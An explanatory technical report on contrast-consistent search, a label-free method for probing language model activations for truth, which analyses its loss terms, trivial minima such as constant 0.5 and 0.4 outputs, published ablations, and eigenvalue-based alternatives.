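# Trivial minima of the contrast-consistent search loss

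## How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. As the model processes a text, every layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). CCS trains a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations without needing statements labeled as true or false. Instead, it relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Its training objective, or loss, measures how far the probe's outputs stray from that rule. Training reduces this loss, but a probe can also reach a low loss in ways that have nothing to do with truth, and these solutions are called trivial or degenerate minima.

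### Why look for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why asking a language model a question may not produce a true answer. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text that human raters score highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. They argue that scaling the model up probably won't help on its own, because the problem lies in the training objective rather than the model's abilities.

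A language model's activations can hold better information than its answer does. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether a proposed answer was correct, then changed the question to whether it was incorrect. Under the negated question, the models' verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.665. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A linear readout of the activations reached 0.802 after the researchers removed the directions tied to how the models were told to express their judgment. This is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but because the researchers fitted the readout with labels, it doesn't show that a search without labels would find it.

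Labels are the obvious way to train a probe when people know the right answers, but they are harder to rely on when people are mistaken or cannot tell. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software package for training contrast-consistent search probes, points out that labels may carry human biases and the limits of human knowledge. A probe trained on human judgments may also learn to predict what people would say about a statement rather than whether it is true, and the two are indistinguishable on questions that people get right.

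### One question from start to finish

CCS requires a set of yes-no questions, $q_1, \dots, q_n$, and treats them all alike. Burns and colleagues give the example "Are cats mammals?"

The first step is to write the question out twice, once with each answer. This gives a contrast pair, such as $x^+$, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and $x^-$, "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true and the other is false, but this step doesn't require knowing which. Any two answers that exclude each other will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

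Next, both texts go through the language model, whose weights stay fixed throughout. For each text, the method uses a single activation $\phi(x)$, a vector of $d$ numbers. Burns and colleagues took it from the last token of the text, by default in the last layer.

The two activations differ for an uninteresting reason, namely that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To take this difference out, CCS subtracts from every $x^+$ activation the mean of all the $x^+$ activations, and does the same separately for the $x^-$ activations:

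$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $i$ indexes the questions, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two means over all $n$ questions, and the tilde marks an activation after subtraction. This subtraction is called contrast-pair normalization. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they consider less essential.

The probe then turns each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the text is true:

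$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $\theta$ has $d$ entries and gives a direction in activation space, and $\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x)$ is the projection of the activation onto it. The scalar $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any real number to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Only $\theta$ and $b$ change during training.

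Suppose, for example, that activations have a single coordinate, with a mean of 4.00 over the "Yes" texts and 1.00 over the "No" texts, and that the "Yes" and "No" cat texts have activations of 4.55 and 0.65 respectively. Subtracting each group's mean gives 0.55 and −0.35. With $\theta = 4$ and $b = 0$, the probe outputs $\sigma(2.2) \approx 0.90$ for "Yes" and $\sigma(-1.4) \approx 0.20$ for "No".

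How good is that? The loss has two terms. The consistency term compares the probability of "Yes" with one minus the probability of "No":

$$L_{\text{cons}}(q_i) = \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2$$

It is zero when the two outputs add up to one. For the cats it is $(0.90 + 0.20 - 1)^2 = 0.01$. On its own this term would accept an output of 0.5 for every text, so Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, the square of the smaller output:

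$$L_{\text{conf}}(q_i) = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

For the cats it is $0.20^2 = 0.04$. The whole loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}}(\theta, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L_{\text{cons}}(q_i) + L_{\text{conf}}(q_i)\big]$$

The cat question contributes 0.05 to the sum. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ step by step to lower the average. The result depends on the starting point, so Burns and colleagues ran the search ten times from random starting directions and kept the run with the lowest loss.

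What remains is to turn two outputs into one answer. Both $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ are estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and since they seldom agree exactly, CCS takes their average:

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]$$

For the cats this is $(0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85$. An average above 0.5 counts as "Yes", so the probe has the right answer.

The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes". A probe that outputs 0.90 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No" has an average of 0.85, while one with those outputs swapped has the same loss and an average of 0.15. The original evaluation computed accuracy under both readings and reported the better one, so the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. Burns and colleagues suggest a way to choose the direction without labels, at least in principle. If two statements land on opposite sides, one of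 them is false, so their conjunction is also false and must land on the false side. In practice, people often use labels instead. The implementation of CCS in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model output, trains the probe without labels and then uses them to choose the direction of the score.

### The bet behind the loss

Nothing in these formulas is specific to truth. As Burns and colleagues openly state, the method assumes that truth has a consistency structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

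This approach looked promising because most properties of a text are the same for both members of a contrast pair. Both cat texts are about animals, in English, and short. A probe that detects any such property gives both texts the same output, and two equal outputs cannot add up to one while the smaller is zero. To minimize the loss, the probe must therefore detect something that flips between $x^+$ and $x^-$. Only the answer word and the truth of the text appear to flip, and the normalization step is meant to deal with the answer word.

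The method also requires a direction in activation space that separates true texts from false ones. The model must therefore be able to judge whether the statement is true, and must do so while processing it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when this holds.

The weak point is the claim that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Schouten and Bloem (2025) remark in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that one would expect the same basic consistency from every yes/no variable, including truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can be the basis of a probe with minimal loss.

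### The first results, and a simpler rival

Burns and colleagues originally tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered review sentiment, topic classification, textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), story completion, yes/no questions and physical common sense. They balanced each dataset so that guessing would score 50%. CCS reached a mean accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly and shifts the threshold between its two possible answers until each comes up equally often. A supervised probe, trained with labels on the same kind of activations, reached 83.7%. All three means exclude one of the six models, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

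On average, contrast-consistent search (CCS) was four percentage points more accurate than prompting, about a quarter of the improvement that labels would have made possible. Its accuracy varied considerably between models. It scored 82.1% on UnifiedQA and 61.7% on GPT-J, and did slightly worse than prompting on RoBERTa.

In another experiment, the researchers put a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question to try to mislead the model's output. With UnifiedQA, the accuracy of prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the outputs, so the drop may come from the oddity of the prompt rather than its falsehood. The experiment still shows that CCS does not merely repeat what the model would have answered.

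The same paper also describes a simpler label-free method, contrastive representation clustering by top principal component (CRC-TPC). It starts with the same contrast pairs and normalized activations, and takes the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for each question. It then projects these differences onto their top principal component, the direction in which they vary most across all the questions, and classifies each question by whether the result is above or below zero. (Which side means "yes" is again open.) CRC-TPC has no consistency or confidence term, and it scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues, whose own experiments largely agree, take this as a sign that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning, and that the consistency loss may not be very important.

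On Llama-2-7b, Schouten and Bloem found that CCS had a mean accuracy of 93% on Amazon product reviews but 54% on RTE, an entailment dataset. On SNLI, another entailment dataset, accuracy at the answer token had a standard deviation of 14 points across random starts. Newer label-free methods score higher than CCS on some benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares CCS with a method that searches for a mutually predictable and logically consistent set of labels. CCS scored 67.0% against 77.0% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 63.0% against 90.9% on TruthfulQA, even with the best layer and the better of the two readings chosen for CCS. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of label-free methods on Llama 3.1, using datasets designed to be less convenient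 than the usual ones, and found none that performed reliably.

### What counts as a minimum

Because the loss is a sum of two terms, a probe can minimize one term while the total stays far from its minimum. For example, if a probe outputs 0 for every text, the confidence term is 0 because the smaller output in each pair is 0, but the consistency term is $(0 + 0 - 1)^2 = 1$, its largest possible value. Each term alone has degenerate solutions like this, so Burns and colleagues use both.

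The whole loss is at its minimum when both terms are zero for every pair, which requires one output to be exactly 0 and the other exactly 1. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach this minimum, and "zero loss" in discussions of CCS means a loss that approaches zero.

A probe can reach zero loss without detecting truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ whenever the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse whenever the number is odd. Every pair adds up to one and every output is certain, so the loss is zero, as it would be for a perfect truth detector. Its ground-truth accuracy, the share of questions on which its answer matches the dataset's label, would be about 50% on a balanced dataset. A similarly useless probe can be selected even if its loss is above zero, because people keep the training run with the lowest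 loss. The loss cannot reveal this failure, and ground-truth accuracy can reveal it only where labels exist. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the failure may go unnoticed in the applications for which people most want label-free methods.

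## The 0.5 solution and the term added to block it

If a probe outputs 0.5 for every text, the two outputs for each question add up to one, and the consistency term is zero. The cat probe with outputs of 0.90 and 0.20 had the right answer but a consistency term of 0.01, so on this term alone it scores worse than a probe that outputs 0.5 for both texts.

The 0.5 probe cannot distinguish "Yes" from "No", because its averaged prediction is always $\frac{1}{2}[0.5 + (1 - 0.5)] = 0.5$, which lies on the boundary between them. The same is true of every other constant solution, since a constant output $k$ gives an average of $\frac{1}{2}[k + (1-k)] = 0.5$. On a balanced dataset such a probe scores 50%.

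### How a linear probe ends up at 0.5

A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Schouten and Bloem, whose probe has no offset $b$, point out two ways a linear probe can produce that input for every training text. Its weights can all be zero, or the training activations can be constant along its direction $\theta$. In the second case, their projections onto $\theta$ are all zero because normalization has already set the mean of each group to zero. ($\theta$ then lies in the null space of the data matrix, which has one activation per row.) In the original version of CCS, which has an offset, $b$ must also be zero. Schouten, Bloem and two co-authors had described the same two routes earlier, in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024).

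Directions without any variation exist whenever there are fewer activations than coordinates, which *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes as quite common. Burns and colleagues, for example, trained on 600 questions from most datasets. With a single prompt template, 600 questions give 1,200 activations, which span at most 1,200 dimensions. If each activation has 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-2-7b, at least 2,896 dimensions remain in which every training text projects to zero. Burns and colleagues usually pooled all the templates for a dataset, about nine on average, which brings the number of activations to roughly 10,800. But they also tried training on very small samples, down to a single contrast pair.

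The training texts all have zero projection onto a direction of this kind, but new texts may not. The probe will give any new text with a nonzero projection an output that its training did not shape.

Even with plenty of data, a probe can reach the 0.5 solution by shrinking its weights to zero. Suppose that $b = 0$ and that the probe is perfectly consistent, so that the inputs to the sigmoid are $z$ for one text of a pair and $-z$ for the other. The outputs add up to one because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. Scaling $\theta$ scales both inputs by the same factor, so the outputs still add up to one and the consistency term stays at zero, even when $\theta = 0$ and the probe outputs 0.5 for every text. Burns and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that ordinarily shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With the consistency term alone, this shrinkage would slowly move the outputs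 of even a perfectly consistent probe toward 0.5.

Outputs close to 0.5 can still be informative. A probe with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 gives the same answer as one with 0.99 and 0.01, and Schouten and Bloem note that the length of $\theta$ does not affect accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues mention a modified form of CCS, by Fry and co-authors (2023), that improved accuracy even though the probes clustered around 0.5, and they take this as a reason to doubt that the outputs are really probabilities. The answer disappears only at exactly 0.5, but the consistency term does not distinguish that point from its surroundings.

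### What the confidence term changes

When both outputs are 0.5, the confidence term (the square of the smaller output) is 0.25, its highest value for outputs that add up to one. The table gives both terms of the loss and their sum for five pairs of outputs.

| Output for $x^+$ | Output for $x^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
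| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss now depends on the length of $\theta$. For a perfectly consistent pair with sigmoid inputs of 1 and −1, the smaller output is about 0.27 and the loss is about 0.07. Doubling $\theta$ makes the inputs 2 and −2 and lowers the loss to about 0.014, and doubling it again lowers it to about 0.0003. The loss therefore falls from the 0.5 solution along every consistent direction that separates the two texts, and it approaches zero as $\theta$ grows.

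Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as imposing the law of excluded middle, by which every statement must be either true or false. The formula fits this reading only loosely, because the term is zero whenever the probe outputs 0 for at least one of the two texts. A probe that outputs 0 for both "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" therefore has a confidence term of zero, even though rejecting both a statement and its negation violates the law.

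*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which still uses the original formula, explains instead that the probe should classify at least one of the two texts confidently. That isn't quite right either, because the original term is low only when the probe confidently classifies at least one text as false. With outputs of 1 and 0.5, the probe confidently classifies the first text as true, but the smaller output is 0.5, so the penalty is still the full 0.25.

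### The opposite failure

A probe that classifies every text as false can bring the confidence term close to zero. A linear probe does this with $\theta = 0$ and a large negative offset $b$. At $b = -5$, for instance, it outputs about 0.007 for every text, and the confidence term is less than 0.0001.

A linear probe needs the offset to classify every text as false. On normalized activations, the projections of the $x^+$ texts average zero, and so do those of the $x^-$ texts, so without an offset the inputs to the sigmoid cannot all be negative. A probe without an offset could still satisfy the confidence term by classifying one text of each pair as false and giving the other any output.

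Each term penalizes a trivial solution that the other allows. If one output in a pair is 0 and the other is $q$, the confidence term is zero and the consistency term is $(q-1)^2$, which falls as $q$ rises toward 1. In the all-false solution, both outputs are 0, so the loss is 1, four times that of the 0.5 solution.

### The best constant output is 0.4

Adding the confidence term also changes which constant is best. If a probe outputs the same number $k$ for every text, its loss is

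$$L(k) = (2k - 1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1.$$

The derivative, $10k - 4$, is zero at $k = 0.4$, where the loss is 0.20. Farquhar and colleagues credit this result to the third footnote of Fabien Roger's 2023 post "What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find".

Lowering both outputs from 0.5 by a small amount $\delta$ raises the consistency term from zero to $4\delta^2$ and lowers the confidence term from 0.25 to $0.25 - \delta + \delta^2$. The total loss falls by $\delta - 5\delta^2$, which is greatest at $\delta = 0.1$, so the best constant output is 0.4. To produce this constant, a linear probe needs $\theta = 0$ and $b = \ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.41$. A probe without an offset cannot do this on normalized data, so its only constant solution is 0.5.

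A probe whose average loss is above 0.20 does worse on its own training objective than a probe that ignores the text.

The pull below 0.5 also affects probes whose outputs vary. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for one text of a pair. An output of 0.1 for the other would be perfectly consistent and give a loss of 0.01. An output of 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.005, because the confidence term falls by more than the consistency term rises. For any given larger output, the original loss is lowest when the two outputs add up to slightly less than one, unless the larger output is exactly 1.

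### A symmetric confidence term

Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this downward bias. They replace the confidence term with one that also counts outputs near 1 as confident:

$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}}(q_i) = \min\{p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-),\; 1 - p(x_i^+),\; 1 - p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

For constants up to 0.5, the loss is the same as before. Above 0.5, the smallest of the four numbers is $1 - k$, and the loss becomes $(2k-1)^2 + (1-k)^2 = 5k^2 - 6k + 2$, which is lowest at $k = 0.6$, again with a value of 0.20. So 0.4 and 0.6 tie, and 0.5 sits on a small hump between them with a loss of 0.25. (Under the original term, a constant 0.6 costs 0.40.)

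Symmetry does not make the outputs add up to one, either. If one output is 0.9, the loss is still lower when the output for the other text is 0.05 than when it is 0.1. The mirror image of this pair, 0.95 and 0.1, now has the same loss.

The original loss favors lower outputs. This bias can affect which probe training finds, but it does not by itself turn a "Yes" into a "No". For example, suppose one probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", and another outputs 0.7 and 0.1. Both have an averaged prediction of 0.8, and in both cases the sum of the outputs differs from one by 0.2. The original loss is 0.13 for the first probe and 0.05 for the second, while the loss with the symmetric term is 0.05 for both. The averaged prediction equals $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}[p(x^+) - p(x^-)]$, which depends only on the difference between the outputs, so lowering both by the same amount does not change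 the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues used the symmetric form in all their experiments, and one of their proofs about arbitrary features relies on it. Schouten and Bloem also adopted it. Used alone, the symmetric term also permits a probe that calls everything true. The consistency term blocks this solution with a penalty of 1, as it does the all-false solution.

### Can training get stuck at a constant?

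The best constant has a loss of 0.20, far above the minimum of zero, but gradient descent could still stop there if it were a local minimum, a point from which every small step raises the loss. The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows that it is not a local minimum.

Take normalized (mean-centered) activations and a probe with $\theta = 0$ and $b \approx -0.41$, so that every output is 0.4. Now change $\theta$ slightly. For question $i$, the output for $x_i^+$ changes by a small amount $a_i$ and the output for $x_i^-$ by $c_i$, and either of these may be negative. The loss for the pair becomes

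$$(a_i + c_i - 0.2)^2 + (0.4 + \min\{a_i, c_i\})^2.$$

Multiplying this out and dropping the squares and products of small quantities leaves

$$0.20 - 0.4(a_i + c_i) + 0.8\min\{a_i, c_i\}.$$

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so $\min\{a_i, c_i\} = \frac{1}{2}(a_i + c_i) - \frac{1}{2}|a_i - c_i|$. After this substitution the sums cancel, and the average over all pairs is

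$$L_{\text{CCS}} \approx 0.20 - 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i - c_i|.$$

To first order, the loss therefore falls by 0.4 times the mean of $|a_i - c_i|$. This mean is zero only if the step moves both outputs of every pair equally, so any other step lowers the loss if it is small enough.

In the cat question, the two normalized activations were 0.55 and −0.35. Moving $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the outputs from 0.4 and 0.4 to about 0.413 and 0.392, and the loss for the pair falls from 0.200 to about 0.191. Moving $\theta$ to −0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.192. Both changes reduce the loss because the distance $|a_i - c_i|$ does not depend on the sign of the difference, just as the finished loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes".

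The same approach works at 0.5, where, to first order, the consistency term does not change and the confidence term changes by $\min\{a_i, c_i\}$. On normalized data, the sums $a_i + c_i$ average zero to first order when only $\theta$ changes, so the loss falls by half the mean of $|a_i - c_i|$. At 0.4, the sums cancel within each pair, so the result does not depend on normalization. The symmetric term gives the same first-order fall at 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, it lowers the loss for any small step that changes the outputs, even one that moves both outputs of a pair together.

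The one exception is when the two texts in every pair have identical activations. No probe can then separate them, so the best constant is also the best solution overall. Burns and colleagues had to guard against this with models such as T5, which process input in an encoder and produce text in a separate decoder. To read activations from the encoder, they put the proposed answer in its input, because otherwise the encoder would have received the same text twice.

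An optimizer that starts exactly at a constant solution could also fail to move. The two outputs are equal there, and because the loss depends on the smaller one, it has a sharp ridge and no well-defined slope. Burns and colleagues started each run from a random $\theta$ of length one, so training began away from that ridge. The calculation does not rule out poor local minima elsewhere.

An output of 0.5 for every text minimizes the consistency term but not the full loss, which is lower at a constant output of 0.4. Neither constant is a local minimum of the full loss as long as some direction separates the two texts of each pair. But the first-order decrease in the loss depends only on how far a direction separates them, and that direction need not be related to which text is true.

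## What else the confidence term does

The confidence term appears to do more than keep probes away from the 0.5 solution. When Schouten and Bloem removed the term in tests on Llama-2-7b and blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, accuracy did not recover.

### Training with one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem took activations from layer 16 and chose five datasets on which the full loss already worked well. Two are sets of reviews (Amazon and IMDb), and three are sets of short statements (comparisons, Spanish–English translations, and claims about which country a city is in). They trained probes on the full loss, on the confidence term alone, and on the consistency term alone, using 30 random starts.

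Schouten and Bloem devised a way to block each of the two routes to the 0.5 solution. To rule out zero weights, they fixed the length of $\theta$ at one. To rule out directions in which the activations don't vary (the null space), they computed the span of the training activations and confined the probe to it. The table gives mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across random starts.

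| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency, unit length | Consistency, null space removed | Consistency, both repairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 | 62 ± 9 | 65 ± 11 | 59 ± 7 |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 | 66 ± 12 | 65 ± 14 | 74 ± 14 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 | 72 ± 13 | 77 ± 14 | 67 ± 12 |
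| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 | 65 ± 11 | 72 ± 13 | 64 ± 9 |
| IMDb | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 | 61 ± 7 | 63 ± 9 | 58 ± 7 |

Removing the confidence term lowered accuracy by 26 to 35 points. With both repairs in place, accuracy rose by 10 points on the translations and fell on the other four datasets. The repairs themselves do no harm, since they changed the full loss's accuracy by at most a point. Removing the consistency term lowered accuracy by 6 points on IMDb and by at most 3 on the other datasets.

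A consistency-only probe may have learned very little. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) found that untrained random directions had a mean accuracy of 64% across their models and datasets. (Random directions can beat 50% partly because the evaluation counts the better of the two readings.) Most of the consistency-only scores are close to 64%, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

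The ablation covers one layer of one model. Schouten and Bloem presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, and no replication on another model appears to have been published. The gap of at least 26 points is too large and regular to be due to the random starts, but its size could well differ in other models.

### Why consistency alone is too easy

Write $s^+ = \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x^+)$ and $s^- = \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x^-)$ for the projections of the two texts, and leave out the offset, as Schouten and Bloem do. Near zero, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $\sigma(s) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{4}$. The two terms of the loss, with the symmetric confidence term that Schouten and Bloem use, are then approximately

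$$L_{\text{cons}} \approx \frac{(s^+ + s^-)^2}{16}, \qquad L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} \approx \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{4}\max\{|s^+|, |s^-|\}.$$

The consistency term depends on the sum of the projections, which is small if they are opposite but also if both are tiny. The confidence term depends on how large the projections are.

Suppose the activations vary a lot along a wide direction and very little along a flat one. Along the wide direction, a pair has projections of 2.0 and −1.6, which give outputs of 0.88 and 0.17 and a consistency term of 0.0024. Along the flat direction, the same pair has projections of 0.02 and 0.01, which give outputs of 0.505 and 0.5025 and a consistency term of 0.00006, about 40 times lower. Yet the flat direction puts both texts on the same side of zero and hardly distinguishes between them. The symmetric confidence term reverses the ranking, because it adds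 0.014 for the wide direction and 0.245 for the flat one.

This explains why the two repairs fail. A probe with weights of length one can still point in a flat direction, and removing the null space excludes only directions in which the data do not vary at all. The probe can still use directions in which the data vary slightly, where the consistency term is close to zero whatever the directions encode.

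Schouten and Bloem conclude that the confidence term does more than prevent the 0.5 solution. One could also say that it prevents a much larger family of solutions, including the exact 0.5 solution, in which outputs stay near 0.5 because the data barely vary. But the term also affects probes whose outputs are far from 0.5, and there it has a side effect.

### The pull toward high variance

If $\theta$ has a fixed length, the projections can grow only if $\theta$ turns toward directions along which the activations vary more. Schouten and Bloem therefore predicted that the confidence term would draw probes toward the top principal components of the activations. To test this, they projected each learned $\theta$ onto the space spanned by the first $K$ principal components and divided the length of the result by the length of $\theta$.

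On IMDb, this share was close to zero for probes trained on consistency alone, and it grew when they added the confidence term. Probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular.)

That is good evidence that the confidence term pulls probes toward high-variance directions, but weaker evidence that the consistency term pushes them away. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 coordinates per activation, so a random direction has a share of about $\sqrt{10/4096} \approx 0.05$ in the first ten components. A probe that hardly moved from its random start would therefore look much like one that training had driven into low-variance directions. In either case, the consistency term alone does not lead the probe to the feature that separates the two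 texts.

Schouten and Bloem give two reasons why high variance should help a probe find the right answer. First, the way people build contrast pairs often makes the contrastive feature, the direction along which the two texts of a pair differ, one of the largest sources of variation. This is especially true at the answer token, which the ablation probably used, since its full-loss accuracies match their answer-token results. The success of the confidence term alone may therefore depend on favorable data. Second, high variance makes consistency meaningful, because if the projections are large and still cancel, the cancellation is unlikely to be due to a lack of variation.

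The confidence term favors high variance even when the contrastive feature is a minor source of variation, so Schouten and Bloem consider the term an imperfect solution. Large projections also do not guarantee accuracy. Fry and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, to train one CCS probe on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder and another on activations from its decoder. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs, but its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

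### Measuring consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem propose to compare the sum of the projections directly with their size. For a given direction, let

$$S = \sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2, \qquad V = \sum_i \big[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\big].$$

$S$ is zero if the projections of the two texts are exactly opposite in every pair, about $V$ if they are unrelated, and $2V$ if they are equal in every pair. A direction is contrast-consistent in the relative sense if $S$ is far below $V$.

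One version of the method minimizes the difference $S - V$ over all directions of length one. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$S - V = 2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-,$$

which is most negative when the projections are both large and opposite. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the matrices that hold the normalized activations of the two groups of texts, one per row. The best direction is the eigenvector of $X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+$ with the lowest eigenvalue, that is, a direction which the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue equals $S - V$ along it. Software can compute this directly, so the method needs no gradient descent and no random start.

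The other version minimizes the ratio $S/V$, which again leads to an eigenvalue problem. In the example above, the ratio is about 0.02 for the wide direction and 1.8 for the flat one, so it ranks them in the opposite order from the consistency term, without any confidence term. Its weakness on small datasets is that it ignores the size of the projections. When there are fewer contrast pairs than coordinates, there are generally directions along which the projections vary but every training pair cancels exactly, and a ratio of zero is then little guide to the ratio on new texts.

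In both versions, one can also start from the differences $s_i^+ - s_i^-$ and find the directions in which they vary most relative to $V$. This gives the same directions in the opposite order.

Schouten and Bloem compared both versions with 30 runs of CCS and with CRC-TPC, which uses the top principal component of the differences. They also read activations at the period after the answer. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

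| Dataset and token | CCS, lowest | CCS, median | CCS, highest | CRC-TPC | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb, answer | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Amazon, period | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| Cities, period | 98 | 98 | 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Comparisons, period | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

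Both versions remove the dependence on the random start, but they don't make difficult datasets easier. They matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where it gave the same accuracy from every start, but they fell below the CCS median on SNLI and did no better than guessing on RTE.

The period-token results also show that giving variance too much weight can lead to the wrong direction. CRC-TPC uses the direction with the most variance, but other directions were more accurate on three datasets. On Amazon, the top principal component of the differences had an accuracy of 53%, while the second had 92%. On the cities, the second had 97%, and on the comparisons, the fourth had 94%. CCS found a good direction in all three cases. It is unclear whether the confidence term alone would have done so, since the ablation probably did not cover the period token.

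The eigenvalues also indicate how many contrast-consistent directions a dataset contains. On Amazon, one eigenvalue stands out clearly. On SNLI, the values are more evenly spread, and Schouten and Bloem found such spreads on the datasets where CCS was least reliable. An eigenvalue that stands out does not show which feature its direction represents. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the leading direction follows sentiment rather than the correct answer.

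CCS results also vary between runs on newer models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), only 70 of 100 CCS runs on Gemma 3 classified generic factual questions with at least 90% accuracy. An eigenvalue method would give one solution instead of 100, but it is an open question whether that solution would reach the same accuracy.

### The midpoint-displacement loss

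Fry and colleagues had earlier arrived at a similar objective by thinking about the sigmoid. It flattens out at both ends, so if both projections of a pair are large and positive, both outputs are close to 1 and the difference between them disappears. To keep the outputs apart, a probe needs projections that are far from each other but have a midpoint near zero. Their midpoint-displacement loss expresses this trade-off for a $\theta$ of length one:

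$$L_{\text{MD}} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2 \;-\; (1 - \lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i^+ - s_i^-)^2.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At $\lambda = 0$ only the differences count, and minimizing the loss is the same as CRC-TPC. At $\lambda = 1$ only the sums count, so flat directions win again. At $\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$ the squares cancel and the loss becomes $\frac{2}{n}\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$, which has the same minimum as Schouten and Bloem's difference version. (Neither paper states this last equivalence, which follows from the algebra.)

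Fry and colleagues searched for the $\lambda$ that gave directions closest to those found by CCS, and the best value was always at least 0.9. The resulting directions were fairly close to those of CCS but not identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.78 between different runs of CCS.

A small weight on the differences can be enough to exclude flat directions, so a weight of 0.9 or more on the sums need not conflict with the ablation, in which the confidence term mattered most. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the loss is about −0.50 for the wide direction and about 0.001 for the flat one.

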